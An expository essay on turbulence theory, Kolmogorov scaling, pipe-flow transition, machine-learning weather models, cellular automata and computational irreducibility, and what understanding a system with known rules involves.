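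Turbulent flow in the kitchen pipe has been within reach of calculation for decades, though the flow around the airliner still is not. Yet engineers still find the pressure drop in a pipe from a formula that Heinrich Blasius fitted to measurements in 1913. For the pipe above, it gives about 1,600 pascals per metre. If the water moved smoothly, the equations would have an exact solution that can be worked out by hand, and the drop would be 320 pascals per metre. A simulation of the turbulent flow gives roughly Blasius's number, but someone who wants to know why it is five times the smooth value, or what it would be in a wider pipe, has to run another simulation or go back to the formula.

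### Too many unknowns

Engineers who design a wing average the equations instead of calculating every eddy, a method that Osborne Reynolds introduced in 1895. At each point, the velocity **u** splits into an average **ū** and a fluctuation **u′**, which averages to zero. Every term in the Navier–Stokes equations keeps its form when averaged except the nonlinear term, because it is a product, and the average of a product is not the product of the averages. If a speed is 1 for half the time and 3 for the other half, its average is 2, and the square of that is 4. But the average of the squares, 1 and 9, is 5. The extra 1 comes from the fluctuations.

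In the averaged equations, the extra appears as a new term at the end:

ρ ( ∂**ū**/∂t + (**ū**·∇)**ū** ) = −∇p̄ + μ∇²**ū** + **F̄** − ρ∇·⟨**u′u′**⟩

The angle brackets mean an average, and ⟨**u′u′**⟩ stands for the average product of every pair of velocity components. These averages, multiplied by the density, are the Reynolds stresses, which act on the average flow much as friction does. When an eddy in a river lifts slow water from the bed and brings fast water down, it slows the upper layer and speeds up the lower one.

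The six different stresses, three average velocities and the average pressure make ten unknowns, but there are only four equations. One can derive exact equations for the stresses by multiplying the original equations by a fluctuation and averaging again. These contain averages of three fluctuations multiplied together, which add ten more unknowns, as well as averages involving the pressure. Equations for the triple products contain products of four, and so on, so there are always more unknowns than equations. This is called the closure problem, and the assumption that ends the sequence is called a closure.

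The most common closure goes back to Joseph Boussinesq in 1877, and treats the eddies as extra viscosity. For a stream with velocity u along it and v across it,

−ρ⟨u′v′⟩ = μₜ · ∂ū/∂y

where y is the distance across the stream. Unlike μ, the eddy viscosity μₜ is not a property of the fluid. It varies from place to place, and something has to supply its value. In the k–ε model, which engineers have used widely since the 1970s, it is

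μₜ = 0.09 · ρ · k²/ε

where k is the kinetic energy of the fluctuations per kilogram. Two further equations describe how k and ε spread through the flow. The model has five constants, including the 0.09, which its developers chose to match experiments on simple flows. It does well on flows like those and can be badly wrong on others, such as air that separates from a wing near stalling.

A closure is a rule for working out the stresses in a turbulent flow from the average flow. A big enough computer could simulate any particular wing without one, but the simulation would give only the stresses on that wing at that speed. Researchers still don't have an accurate general closure, even though they have had complete simulations of flow in pipes and channels, with every stress included, for decades. Such a rule may not exist, because the stresses at one place can depend on what the flow was doing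 somewhere else. Either way, the gap is in theory, because researchers know the basic law but have no law for the averages.

### What Kolmogorov worked out without solving anything

In 1941 the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov found laws for some averages without needing a closure. He supposed that as energy passes from large eddies to small ones, the eddies lose all trace of how the flow was stirred, so a spoon and a propeller should produce the same small eddies. For eddies much smaller than the largest but much larger than η, viscosity should not matter either, so ε should be the only property of the flow that affects their averages.

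This is enough to find how the energy is spread over eddies of different sizes, as Kolmogorov's student Alexander Obukhov showed the same year. Let E(k) be the energy per kilogram for each unit of wavenumber k, where k is 2π divided by the size of the eddy. (This k has nothing to do with the one in the k–ε model.) E has units of m³/s², ε has units of m²/s³, and k has units of 1/m. Suppose that

E(k) = C · ε^a · k^b

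The seconds match only if 3a = 2, so a is 2/3. The metres match only if 2a − b = 3, so b is −5/3:

E(k) = C · ε^(2/3) · k^(−5/3)

The argument doesn't require solving an equation of motion. It doesn't give the constant C, which has been measured at about 1.6, but the −5/3 slope appears in wind tunnels and in simulations. The slope expresses the same law that underlies Lorenz's limit on forecasts, that an eddy's speed is proportional to the cube root of its size.

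Kolmogorov's other result of 1941 comes from the Navier–Stokes equations themselves. Take two points a distance r apart, and let δu be the difference between their velocities along the line that joins them. Then

⟨δu³⟩ = −(4/5) · ε · r

This four-fifths law contains no fitted constant. When δu is negative, the fluid at the two points is moving closer together, and the law's minus sign means that strong negative differences outweigh strong positive ones. It also means that, on average, energy passes from large eddies to small ones, as it must if large eddies break up into smaller ones.

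The proof assumes that the turbulence has the same statistics everywhere and in every direction, and that ε does not fall to zero as the viscosity does. Nobody has derived this last assumption from the equations, though experiments support it strongly. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports that it also held in the 35-trillion-point simulation, where the average rate of energy loss was nearly independent of viscosity at high Reynolds numbers. The Re³ estimate of the computation required also rests partly on measurement, because it uses the formula ε = U³/L, which depends on the same assumption.

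### Rare and violent spots

If ε were all that mattered, the average of δu raised to any power p would be proportional to r^(p/3). For p = 3 this agrees with the four-fifths law. For other powers, the measured exponents differ:

| Power p | Kolmogorov's exponent, p/3 | Measured exponent, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.78 |
| 8 | 2.67 | 2.2 |

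The gap is tiny for p = 2, so the −5/3 spectrum, which depends on squares of velocities, works very well. The gap grows at high powers, where rare large values dominate the average. If the distance between two points is made a hundred times smaller, Kolmogorov's exponent for p = 8 makes the average fall by a factor of about 215,000, while the measured exponent makes it fall by a factor of only about 25,000.

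This departure from Kolmogorov's scaling, called intermittency, arises because turbulence loses energy unevenly. One flow could lose energy at a rate of 1 everywhere, and another at a rate of 10 in a tenth of the fluid and zero in the rest. Both have an average rate of 1, but the average of the squared rate is 1 in the first and 10 in the second. Kolmogorov used the average rate, but real turbulence is more like the second flow, with thin tubes and sheets of violent motion in much calmer fluid.

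Kolmogorov revised his theory in 1962 to let the rate vary from place to place. If its logarithm follows a bell curve, the exponent becomes

p/3 − m · p(p − 3)/18

With m set to 0.22, this formula matches the whole table. But m comes from the data, and the formula cannot be right for very high powers, because its exponents start to fall once p passes about 15, which cannot happen in an incompressible fluid. Later models avoid this problem and agree with the measurements about equally well up to the eighth power. No one has derived any of them from the Navier–Stokes equations.

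Direct simulations have mostly added to what needs explaining, even though they contain the velocity at every point, let researchers calculate any statistic, and agree with experiments. δu can also be the difference in the velocity component perpendicular to the line joining the two points. Theorists had generally assumed that this difference would have the same exponents as the difference along the line. In simulations, its exponents stop rising at about 2 once p reaches about 10, and no existing model accounts for this. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says that Yeung's simulation confirmed that corrections for intermittency are stronger than people commonly assume.

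Researchers even interpret the data differently. Yeung's group compared the rate of energy loss with enstrophy, which measures how strongly the fluid is swirling at each point, and found that extreme values are more common in enstrophy and that the gap between the two hardly changes with the Reynolds number. *Information-theoretic characterization of turbulence intermittency* (2025) analysed simulation data with a measure of uncertainty and found that energy loss and enstrophy are equally intermittent. It also found that intermittency grows with the logarithm of the Reynolds number, where most studies report a power law. Some of the disagreement may arise because the two groups used different measures, but more computing power won't show which measure matters. Yeung told Georgia Tech when announcing the work on Frontier that for turbulence "theories are incomplete".

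Cremades, Hoyas and Vinuesa tried to explain more from simulation data by using a neural network. They simulated a flow, stored 20,000 snapshots of about 10 million points each, and used half of them to train the network to predict how the flow moves forward. They then used SHAP values, which score how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output, to find the regions of the flow that most affect what happens next. Some structures that textbooks have treated as important for decades turned out to matter little. These results could help engineers reduce drag by suggesting where to intervene. However, the scores describe what the network relies on, which is evidence about the fluid only if the network bases its predictions on what drives the flow.

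### A puff of turbulence in 200 kilometres of pipe

The onset of turbulence in pipes is a more encouraging case. Osborne Reynolds studied it in 1883 with glass tubes in a tank of water, letting a thin stream of dye into each tube along with the water. At low speeds, the dye ran down the tube in a straight line. At higher speeds, it broke up some way along and coloured the water from wall to wall. Reynolds tried tubes of different widths and varied the water's viscosity by heating or cooling it. He found that the onset of turbulence depended on what is now called the Reynolds number.

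The threshold he found depended on how disturbed the water was. In very still water, the dye stayed in a straight line until the Reynolds number reached about 13,000, and later experimenters with smoother pipes kept the flow steady up to 100,000. But if the water was already disturbed, it stayed turbulent down to about 2,000. In between, turbulence often came in patches, which Reynolds called flashes, with smooth flow before and after them.

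The standard way to calculate a threshold is to add a tiny disturbance to the smooth flow and see whether it grows. In 1923 G. I. Taylor used this method to calculate how fast cylinders must rotate for bands to appear in the fluid between them, as in the experiment that Feynman described to his students. The method gives no threshold for flow in a pipe, because tiny disturbances appear to die out at every Reynolds number. Only a big enough disturbance makes pipe flow turbulent, and there is no obvious way to tell from the equations whether the turbulence will then last.

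Kerstin Avila, David Moxey and colleagues answered this in *The Onset of Turbulence in Pipe Flow* (2011) by treating the patches as a population. At Reynolds numbers near 2,000, a patch, or puff, is about twenty pipe widths long and drifts downstream with the water. It can suddenly die out or split into two puffs. As with radioactive decay, the chance of either event doesn't depend on the puff's age. As the Reynolds number rises, puffs live longer and split sooner. Where puffs die faster than they split, all the turbulence eventually disappears, however long it takes, but at higher Reynolds numbers splitting is faster and the turbulence spreads.

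A puff's average time to die and its average time to split are equal at a Reynolds number of about 2,040, give or take 10. Both times are then about 20 million times as long as the water takes to travel one pipe width. In a pipe one centimetre wide, a puff would drift for eleven days and cover 200 kilometres, too far for anyone to watch. But because the events are memoryless, the team could find these times from much shorter pipes. If one puff in a thousand dies on its way down a pipe, the average lifetime is about a thousand trips. They created a great many puffs, counted how many died or split before the end of the pipe, and extended the curves of the two average times to the point where they cross. Their direct simulations also showed puffs splitting in the same way.

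Computing power helped, but the main advance was to count puffs instead of looking for a disturbance that grows. Counting puffs also connected pipe flow with directed percolation, a problem in statistical physics. In directed percolation, each site in a row is either active or dead. At every step, an active site has some probability of activating its neighbours, and a dead site can become active only if a neighbour is active. Below a critical probability, all activity dies out. Just above it, the share of active sites rises in proportion to the excess over the critical probability, raised to the power 0.276. This exponent is the same for a wide range of rules.

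The French physicist Yves Pomeau suggested in 1986 that turbulence might begin like this, because smooth fluid becomes turbulent only when turbulent fluid touches it. In 2016 Grégoire Lemoult, Björn Hof and colleagues measured the exponent as about 0.28 for fluid between two cylinders, in a gap so narrow that the turbulence could spread only around it. Pipes are harder to study because everything near the threshold takes so long. In *Directed percolation and puff jamming near the transition to pipe turbulence* (2024), Lemoult and another team measured how pairs of puffs affect each other and used the results in simple models that could run for much longer. They concluded that pipes belong to the same class. Somewhat above the threshold, the puffs also delay each other, like cars in a traffic jam.

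This coarse-grained description replaces the velocity at billions of points with a row of puffs and a few rates, which are enough to predict how flow in a pipe will behave near the threshold without simulating the water. The rates still come from experiments or simulations, and no one has derived the figure of 2,040 from the Navier–Stokes equations with pen and paper.

### Weather forecasts without the equations

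Weather services have forecast by computer since the 1950s, by solving equations for the atmosphere step by step. A global model today has grid cells roughly ten kilometres across, so it needs closures for clouds and for any eddies smaller than that. In the past few years, several groups have trained neural networks on about forty years of past weather to forecast without the equations. A typical network predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its present state. The program then feeds that prediction back into the network to forecast the next six hours.

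In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made such a network, the AIFS, part of its regular service, alongside its physics-based model. ECMWF reported that the network did up to 20 percent better on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The US weather agency NOAA followed in December. It said its network needed 0.3 percent of the computing resources of its conventional model and predicted cyclone tracks better at long range, but predicted cyclone strength less accurately.

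Ilan Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more detailed comparison in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2025). Their network, GenCast, produces a set of different forecasts to show how uncertain the outlook is. They trained it on weather up to 2018 and compared its forecasts for 2019 with those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, then the leading system of this kind. The test covered 1,320 combinations of quantity, height and time ahead, such as the temperature at a given altitude in five days. GenCast was more accurate on 97.2 percent of them. It produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on a single chip, whereas a physics-based ensemble takes hours on a supercomputer.

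In one way this resembles Balmer's formula for hydrogen, which also predicted cases Balmer had not seen but did not explain them. These networks still depend partly on the equations, though. A physics-based model helped produce the record of past weather they learn from, by filling in the atmosphere between observations. Such a model usually also provides the starting state for each new forecast.

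The networks are also less reliable on weather unlike anything in their training data. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed all cyclones of categories 3 to 5 from one network's training data. The network failed to forecast category 5 storms, predicting weaker ones instead. When they removed the strong cyclones from only one ocean, the network could still forecast them there, so it had learned something general from the other oceans. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found the same year that ECMWF's physics-based model outperformed the leading networks on record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

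A network that forecasts well can also be wrong about the atmosphere in other ways. Tobias Selz and George Craig tested Huawei's network, Pangu-Weather, in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2023). They ran it from pairs of starting states that differed slightly. Differences about as large as the errors in real measurements grew much as they do in a physics-based model. Very small differences should have grown quickly at first, for the reasons Lorenz gave, but they did not. Anyone who used the network to find out how far ahead weather can be forecast would wrongly conclude that, with good enough measurements, there is no limit.

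## Systems with no shortcut to their future

Neural networks can forecast the weather well without solving the equations step by step. Some systems may have no such shortcut, and then the only way to learn what they will do is to run them.

This is hard to study in fluids, because every simulation of a fluid is approximate. Cellular automata are simpler systems, made of a row or grid of cells, each in one of a few colours. At every step, all the cells change at once according to the colours around them. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) points out that a computer can run a cellular automaton exactly.

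### Two rules and one black cell

In the simplest automata, the cells form a row, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule sets the next colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

Rule 90 makes a cell black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Under Rule 30, a cell whose left neighbour was white turns black if the cell itself or its right neighbour was black. If the left neighbour was black, the result is the opposite. From a single black cell, the two rules give:

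| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | ■ | ■ |
| 1 | ■□■ | ■■■ |
| 2 | ■□□□■ | ■■□□■ |
| 3 | ■□■□■□■ | ■■□■■■■ |
| 4 | ■□□□□□□□■ | ■■□□■□□□■ |
| 5 | ■□■□□□□□■□■ | ■■□■■■■□■■■ |

Starting from a single black cell, Rule 90 reproduces the pattern of odd numbers in Pascal's triangle. Each number in the triangle is the sum of the two above it, and a sum is odd when exactly one of the two is odd, which matches Rule 90's condition for a black cell. If we number every second cell from the left edge, starting at zero, then after t steps cell k is black if the binomial coefficient C(t, k) is odd. The cells in between are white.

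The binomial coefficient C(t, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k has a 1 in the same place in t, so we can tell whether it is odd without calculating it. For example, 6 is 110 in binary and 2 is 010, so C(6, 2), which is 15, is odd. But 3 is 011, with a 1 in the last place where 6 has a 0, so C(6, 3), which is 20, is even.

This works because the numbers in row t are the coefficients of (1 + x)ᵗ. Squaring 1 + x gives 1 + 2x + x², which is 1 + x² if we ignore even coefficients. Squaring again gives 1 + x⁴. Since 6 is 4 + 2,

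(1 + x)⁶ = (1 + x)⁴ (1 + x)² → (1 + x⁴)(1 + x²) = 1 + x² + x⁴ + x⁶

The powers that survive are the sums one can make from 4 and 2, the binary parts of 6.

Running Rule 90 for a million steps takes about a trillion cell updates. But a million has only twenty binary digits, 11110100001001000000, and comparing them with the binary digits of 64 and 32 shows that cell 64 will be black and cell 32 will be white.

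Nobody knows a shortcut like this for Rule 30. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the column of cells directly below the first black one. He asked whether the column ever becomes periodic, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes effort at least proportional to n. Running the rule takes effort proportional to n². The column doesn't become periodic in its first billion cells, of which 500,025,038 are black. All three questions still appear to be open.

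The mathematician Erica Jen came closest to answering the first question. According to MathWorld, she proved that two adjacent columns can't both become periodic. In Rule 30, a cell's new colour, its old colour and its right neighbour's old colour together determine its left neighbour's old colour. If two adjacent columns repeated from some step on, the next column to the left would therefore repeat with the same period, and so would every column beyond it. A column far enough to the left stays white for more than one period after that step, so it would have to stay white forever. But the left edge of the pattern is always black and eventually reaches that column, which is a contradiction. No one has found a version of this argument that works for one column.

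Parts of Rule 30's pattern are regular. For example, the diagonals along its right edge repeat, and *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* studies a sequence that determines their periods. The sequence has no obvious regularity, and its first 41 terms came from running that edge of the pattern for 2⁴⁰ rows, about a trillion.

### Computational irreducibility

In 1985 Wolfram called a system computationally irreducible if the only way to know its state after n steps is to work through all n of them. He conjectured that most systems with complicated behaviour are irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, found the idea appealing but too loosely defined. For example, a program could store every row of the cellular automaton Rule 30 with one cell flipped, then flip it back at the end. It would never pass through the automaton's real states, but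 it would not save any work. Also, for any single n there is a very fast program that simply prints the answer, so the question only makes sense for a program that has to work for every n.

Zwirn and Delahaye define irreducibility using the fastest program that lists the system's states in order. If this program takes a time T(n) to reach the nth state, an average step takes T(n)/n. The system is irreducible if every other program that can find the nth state for every n produces, along the way, a series of intermediate results from which one fixed procedure can recover all the earlier states. The time needed to recover each state must become negligible compared with T(n)/n as n grows. Roughly, any program that finds the nth state must come close to computing all the states before it. Zwirn and Delahaye proved that, for a system that is irreducible in this sense, no program can be faster than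 the fastest simulation by more than a constant factor.

Rule 90 is not irreducible. Listing its first n rows takes time proportional to n², but the binary comparison gives row n in time proportional to n, about as long as it takes to write the row down. Rule 30 and the sequence of prime numbers may be irreducible, but Zwirn and Delahaye left proving irreducibility for any explicit system as an open problem. Twelve years later, Zwirn (2023) wrote in *Explaining Emergence* that such a proof was still out of reach, and that nobody had formally shown that irreducible functions exist.

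*A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (2023) appears to contradict this by calling it straightforward to prove that any Turing-complete computation is irreducible. A system is Turing-complete, or universal, if it can carry out any calculation that a computer can. But the paper defines irreducibility differently, by whether the computing times of successive steps simply add up, and doesn't require every program to pass near the earlier states. Zwirn and Delahaye also give a theorem that nobody can speed up a universal machine, across everything it can compute, by more than a factor of about (log n)² for an input of length n.

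Theorems like these don't identify which calculations are slow. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, but its future is easy to predict if all its cells start white, because they stay white. Rule 30 might likewise be hard to predict from some starting rows and easy from a single black cell. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) has a theorem that rules out shortcuts for almost all starting states, but the theorem follows directly from a definition of irreducibility that already assumes there are no shortcuts.

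### Behaviour that only a simulation reveals

In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau used a similar idea to define emergence. He called a system's large-scale behaviour weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale rules and the starting state but can be derived from them only by simulation. Strong emergence is a much bolder claim. British philosophers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries held that some arrangements of parts produce new forces that do not reduce to the forces between the parts.

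Zwirn's account of emergence is close to Bedau's. He treats irreducibility as a property of the system, but attributes our surprise to our inability to follow thousands of steps in our heads. A creature that could follow them would be surprised only by longer calculations.

One of Zwirn's examples shows how hard it is to be sure that a behaviour is weakly emergent. In Langton's ant, an imaginary ant walks on a grid of white squares. It turns left on a white square and right on a black one, changes the square's colour and moves forward one square. For about 10,000 steps its path looks random. Then it builds a straight road by repeating the same 104 steps forever. Nobody knows how to derive this from the rules without running them. But once the ant has started on its road, we can work out where it will be after a billion steps by dividing by 104. So a simulation can reveal a shortcut that makes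 further simulation unnecessary. Anyone who calls the pattern of Rule 30 weakly emergent is assuming that nobody will ever find such a shortcut for it.

### Simple rules for blocks of cells

A proof that Rule 30 is irreducible would rule out only shortcuts that get every cell right. Before Goldenfeld and three other physicists studied thermal noise in turbulence, he and Navot Israeli had looked for less detailed forecasts. They reported their first results in 2004, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, and gave a fuller account in 2006, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*.

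They divided the row into blocks of N cells. For every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, they ran the automaton for N steps and recorded what happened to the middle block. Then they merged the 2ᴺ possible patterns of a block into a smaller number of colours. Whenever two sets of three blocks looked the same after merging, their results had to look the same too. If they always did, the merged colours followed a rule of their own:

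P( fᴺ(a) ) = g( P(a) ) for every starting row a

Here f is the original rule, P is the merging step and g is the new, coarse-grained rule. Running f for N steps and then merging gives the same row as merging first and then running g for one step. If the two results differed in even one case, the researchers had to try a different way of merging or a different block size.

Rule 146 is one of their examples. It makes a cell black in three cases, when the left neighbour, the cell and the right neighbour were white-white-black, black-white-white or all black. From most starting rows, the pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. Three adjacent black cells can come only from five in the previous row, because the other two cases can't overlap to produce them. By the same reasoning, the five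 must come from seven and the seven from nine. Those nine cells are the original block and its two neighbours, so every three steps the blocks follow Rule 128, which makes a cell black only if it and both its neighbours were black.

Rule 128 is easy to predict because a black stretch loses one cell at each end at every step. In the same way, a solid stretch of 300 black cells under Rule 146 disappears after exactly 150 steps, whatever surrounds it. Changing one of the disordered cells nearby can have effects that spread without limit, but they never alter the forecast for the solid stretches. An automaton can therefore be irreducible cell by cell and still have a predictable coarse-grained description, as long as the coarse-graining discards the details that make the automaton hard to predict.

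Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained rules for 240 of the 256 automata. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour reversals. The failures may only reflect a lack of computing power, as the researchers suspected. There are 65,534 ways to merge blocks of four cells into two colours, but over four billion ways to merge blocks of five.

The automata are less predictable than the count of 240 suggests. With blocks of six cells, the coarse-grained version of Rule 110 still has 63 of the original 64 patterns. Rule 110 also has a much simpler version, but only because the rule never produces the pattern white-black-white-black-white. This version merges all other five-cell patterns into one colour, so we can use it to forecast only that the missing pattern will stay absent.

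Israeli and Goldenfeld had a better example in a 14-colour automaton that Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik had designed to imitate every other automaton. The design left some entries in the rule table blank. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in so that the cell kept its colour, they could merge pairs of cells into single cells with four possible colours, which never change. These colours mark three kinds of permanent structure. One can predict where these structures will be at any future time, even though no general method can predict everything else the automaton will do.

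Israeli and Goldenfeld also required an exact match for every starting row, which is a stricter standard than most of science uses. Kolmogorov's laws, for example, describe only averages. By that looser standard, even Rule 30 is predictable. About 50.0025 percent of the first billion cells in its central column are black, so it is safe to predict that about half of the next million will be too, though nobody has proved that the proportion stays near half.

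### Fluids that compute

Some questions are undecidable, meaning that no general method can answer them. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. If one could, someone could use it to write a program D that reads the text of any program and determines whether that program would stop if given its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible. There are also undecidable questions about any system that can imitate every program, because a general method for predicting the system's future would also reveal which programs stop.

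Cristopher Moore showed in the early 1990s that smooth motion in three-dimensional space can imitate a universal computer in this way, according to *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues, 2025). He also asked whether a fluid could do it. Cardona, Miranda and colleagues proved in *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (2020) that a fluid can, at least if it has no viscosity. Such a fluid obeys the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without the viscous term.

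The basic idea is to store the computer's memory in the position of a speck of dust. The memory is a long row of 0s and 1s with a marker at the current place. The digits to the left of the marker give one coordinate of the speck in binary, and those to the right give the other. Moving the marker one place roughly doubles one coordinate and halves the other, which amounts to stretching a surface in one direction and squeezing it in the other. The flow carries the speck around a loop and back to the surface, at the point that represents the next step of the program. If the program ever stops, the speck enters a certain region, so no general method can tell whether a speck will ever get there. *Looking at Euler flows through a contact mirror* (2021) adds that in some flows of this kind it is undecidable whether a speck's path ever repeats.

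These flows do not occur in rivers. Cardona and colleagues' fluid fills a closed, curved three-dimensional space, and *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) explains that they adjusted how distance is measured in that space to suit the flow. A second construction works in ordinary space but tolerates only disturbances that fade rapidly with distance. Both flows are steady, so only the speck's path is undecidable. *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021) extends the result to the evolution of the flow itself, in a space that may have as many as 10³⁵ dimensions.

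Viscosity would normally slow a flow like Cardona and colleagues' so quickly that the speck would travel only a finite distance, so the computation would end after a limited number of steps. Dyhr and colleagues avoid this with a flow in which the viscous term is zero everywhere, so it can continue forever at any viscosity. Such a flow exists only in spaces of certain shapes, again with distances adjusted to fit. These spaces have no walls, whereas real water in a pipe sticks to the sides. Nobody knows whether a viscous flow that changes with time could be universal.

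The speck's position would also have to be infinitely precise. On a surface one metre across, the 33rd binary digit of a coordinate corresponds to about a tenth of a nanometre, the width of an atom. Real water could therefore store only a few dozen digits, and the jostling of its molecules would scramble many of those. Dyhr and colleagues acknowledge that disturbances can destroy a flow's ability to compute, and that viscosity does not change this fragility. These proofs do not involve the irregular eddies behind a bridge post.

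### Impossible, slow or too expensive

Undecidability usually arises in questions about unlimited time, such as whether the speck will *ever* reach the region. Anyone can find out whether it gets there within a million laps by following it for a million laps. Forecasts are usually for a particular date, so undecidability rarely prevents them.

A problem can also be decidable but hard in the worst case, and a standard example is finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Every known method has a worst-case running time that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of cities. Yet many real lists are much easier, and in 2006 a team of mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points and proved that no other was shorter.

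Other calculations are hard in practice, meaning that they need more computation than anyone can carry out. Complexity theorists count a problem as easy if the computation it needs grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Simulating turbulence is easy in this sense, because the computation grows as a fixed power of the Reynolds number, but simulating the flow over an aeroplane wing still takes more computation than is available.

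Extra processors don't always make a computation faster. Frontier can divide a fluid among thousands of nodes, but all of them have to finish one time step before any can start the next. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* describes a widespread but unproven belief that some problems are inherently sequential, so that one processor can solve them in reasonable time but many working together can't do it much faster.

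A system without a shortcut can still take little computation to run. A laptop can produce the first thousand rows of Rule 30 in a fraction of a second, so someone who only wants those rows hardly needs a faster method. A proof that a problem is undecidable or hard in the worst case does little to establish how much computation a particular case takes, and this also applies to proofs about how hard it is to find circuits in neural networks.

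## What counts as understanding a system whose rules are known

A laptop can simulate a double pendulum, and a larger computer can simulate turbulent water in a kitchen pipe. In some parts of chess, computers have worked out the best move in every position. If being able to compute an outcome were enough for understanding, people would understand all three systems. Most physicists and philosophers who have written about understanding require more, but they disagree about what. Some require that a person can see roughly what the rules lead to without a full calculation, some require answers to what-if questions, and some require a description much shorter than the behaviour itself.

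### Chess endings that computers have solved

A chess endgame table covers every position that can arise with a given small set of pieces. The program that builds it works backwards, starting with a list of the positions in which one king is in checkmate. Any position from which a player can move into one of these is a win for that player. A position is a loss for the player to move if every available move leads to a position that the opponent wins. The program repeats these two steps until it finds no more wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. Tables now exist for all endings with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. They cover more than 400 trillion positions, and a compact version fits into less than 20 terabytes.

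Ken Thompson, who built many of the early tables, tested one in the late 1970s on the American grandmaster Walter Browne. Browne had a queen against a rook, which chess books call a win, and a computer defended by following the table. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves, but Browne couldn't win within the 50 the rules allow. He studied the ending, tried again, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. In 1983 another of Thompson's tables showed that two bishops generally beat a lone knight, though the win can take 66 moves. Textbooks had taught for over a century that the knight could hold out in a certain defensive position.

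In 1991 the computer scientist Lewis Stiller found a position with a rook and knight against two knights in which the stronger side needs 243 perfect moves to reach a simpler winning position. Tim Krabbé, a Dutch novelist and strong chess player, thought a grandmaster would handle such endings no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

Other endings in the same tables are easy. With a king and rook against a bare king, a beginner can learn to confine the enemy king to a rectangle with the rook, bring up their own king, and shrink the rectangle until the enemy king runs out of room. This method wins, though it takes a few more moves than perfect play, which never needs more than 16. Computers have solved both this ending and Stiller's completely, so a lack of computation doesn't explain why Stiller's is harder for people.

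### Knowing the rules

Knowing the rules is the easiest standard to meet, and it has some appeal in physics. The ancient astronomer Ptolemy could predict where the planets would appear without knowing why his methods worked. *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (Sanjuán, 2020) contrasts him with Newton, who found the differential equations that govern the planets' motion. Sanjuán calls finding the equation the key to understanding, and says that reducing a complicated phenomenon to a simple set of rules implies understanding it.

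Equating understanding with knowing a system's laws fits the history of astronomy, because Ptolemy lacked the laws. It works less well for systems whose laws we already know, such as the double pendulum, water and chess. A child can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, and by this standard would then also understand Stiller's endgame.

Someone can know a system's rules without knowing everything that follows from them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) opens with Alan Turing's remark that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to assuming that when a mind learns a fact, it learns all the consequences at once. Aaronson explains that most formal theories of knowledge make this assumption, because they treat a person who knows certain facts as knowing everything that can be deduced from them.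 Such a person, called logically omniscient, would know Fermat's Last Theorem just from knowing the rules of arithmetic, though it took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove, and would know whether White can force a win just from knowing the rules of chess.

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka named this the problem of logical omniscience. Aaronson's version of the challenge is to explain how people can learn new things "without leaving their armchairs". One could avoid the problem by listing the facts a person knows and ignoring what follows from them, but the list would not explain how or why the person knows them.

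Another philosopher, Robert Stalnaker, gives a harder version of the problem. Many people can check in their heads that 43 × 37 is 1,591, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) is 1,600 − 9. But most of them will be stuck if asked for the prime factors of 1,591. The same fact answers both questions, so it is unclear whether these people know it.

Aaronson suggests that knowing how is often more basic than knowing that. Knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge means having a procedure that answers a large family of questions in a reasonable time. The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, while the fastest known method for factoring an n-digit number on an ordinary computer takes roughly 2 to the power n^(1/3), which eventually grows much faster. People can therefore have a good procedure for multiplication and none for factoring, so it is no surprise that they can multiply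 37 by 43 but not factor 1,591.

His example of prime numbers comes closest to a fully specified system. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1" also picks out exactly one number, and a simple program would eventually find it, yet nobody would say that this larger prime was known. There is a fast procedure for writing out the digits of the known prime, but only a definition and a search for the larger one. Someone who has the Navier–Stokes equations and a starting state is in a similar position regarding the flow an hour later.

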